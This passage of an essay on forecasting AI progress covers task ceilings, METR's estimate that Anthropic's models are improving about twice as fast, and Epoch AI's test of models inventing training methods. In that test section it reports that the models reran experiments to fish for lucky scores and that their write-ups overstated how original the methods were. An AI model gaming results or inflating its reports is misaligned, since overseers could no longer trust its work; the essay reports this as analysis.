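The two ends of the range are not quite comparable, however. The 2021 figure is an average over a set of problems, while the proofs are successes on particular problems, and nobody outside the companies knows how many the models failed to solve. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program can check a proof and reward the model during training. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will cross the range in office work such as writing to an angry customer, where no program can decide whether the tone is right.

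### Tasks with a ceiling

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world tasks at which people are so limited that AI can far outperform them, as it did in chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

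Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average better than 0.21, and a fairly ordinary one is already close to that.

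There is also a limit to how far a program can surpass people at draughts. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect program can't beat a person who makes none. AI Impacts knows of no such limit in chess.

The proofs of 2026 show that mathematics has no ceiling near the human level, or at least that nobody had reached it. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions, because a proof doesn't depend on luck or on how stubborn another person is. But their essay treats chess as an unusual case, which is much harder to do with mathematics because engineers, economists and cryptographers all depend on it.

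Narayanan and Kapoor also think the right comparison is with people who have tools, because technology has always extended what people can do. This is sensible, but the tools need a limit. If they include the latest AI, people can never do worse than AI, because they can submit its answer. A forecaster could instead limit people to the tools of a particular year. Mathematicians in 2020 had powerful computers and proof checkers and still could not settle any of the three problems, so by that standard the solutions are superhuman. Letting people use the latest AI makes more sense if the question is whether an AI system acting alone could outwit everyone else.

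Limits on how well a task can be done do little to weaken the claim about 2030. For example, the best possible payroll has no mistakes, and a good clerk already comes close to that. AI could never be much more accurate than the clerk, but the claim only requires it to be about as good.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters predict when the pace of AI research will change, which doesn't require them to decide how closely the systems resemble people. Anthropic's safety policy includes one such change, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if Anthropic's models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if automation, rather than extra computing, is a plausible cause.

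The best evidence about this event is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

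METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

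Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. The evidence from public models alone is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that without the unreleased models, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's access is a good reason to take its conclusion seriously, but the report can't settle the question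 for forecasters who need public evidence. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met its own threshold, but someone who preferred the 1.4 figure could reasonably disagree.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra's estimate goes like this:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of it and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
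2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much as people alone would supply.

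Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. But employees are not very good at judging this. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) considered it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a more than twofold gain in a researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good as it used to be, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Depending on the evidence, the gain could be from about two to twelve times.

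### Whether AI can have the ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could do a piece of AI research from beginning to end. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. The standard to beat was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

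Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5's record of its work includes the phrase "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but still didn't match it.

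This result comes from one task, and Epoch AI expects later models to improve quickly. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome. Agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because a research team can go much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide what to try. METR concluded that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

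The failures matter more for extrapolation. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But if people still have to supply the ideas, they will become the bottleneck as everything else gets faster. A forecaster who relies on the projection should therefore watch tests like Epoch AI's. A model that scored above 100% would have found a better method than the researchers did. The scale would still work because it measures the gain in performance rather than comparing the method with a person's work.

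### What can still support a date

Time horizons, percentiles and expert marking all stop working once no person can do the task. A few other kinds of evidence don't.

Some results are easy to check even if they were hard to find. The proof checker Lean, for example, can verify a proof that no mathematician could have written. Forecasting from such results also requires counting them over time. METR has begun to examine the record of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. The count needs to include failures, or at least be based on a list of problems fixed in advance, because companies mostly publish their successes.

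Matches between new and old machines can also measure improvement without a human player. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. Quantities such as speed and cost work equally well as measures. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

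Lastly, a forecaster could predict the pace of progress itself, for example that before 2030 some developer's models will improve for a whole year at four times the pace of 2024–2025, without faster growth in training compute. Judges could settle that forecast without testing anyone, provided the developer shared the figures. This evidence is best for predicting when systems will reach a further point on a scale. It can't give a date for "superintelligence" until somebody says what such a system would have to do.

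The pace of progress also affects the claim about 2030. Epoch AI has fitted several curves to the record of AI abilities, from a straight line to an exponential, and curves that fit the past about equally well can diverge widely within three years. At today's steady pace of 29 points a year on the capability index, AI won't be able to do a desk job that needs 120 more points until early 2031, too late for the claim to hold. If the pace stays the same in 2027 but doubles each year after that, AI will be able to do the job in the spring of 2029.
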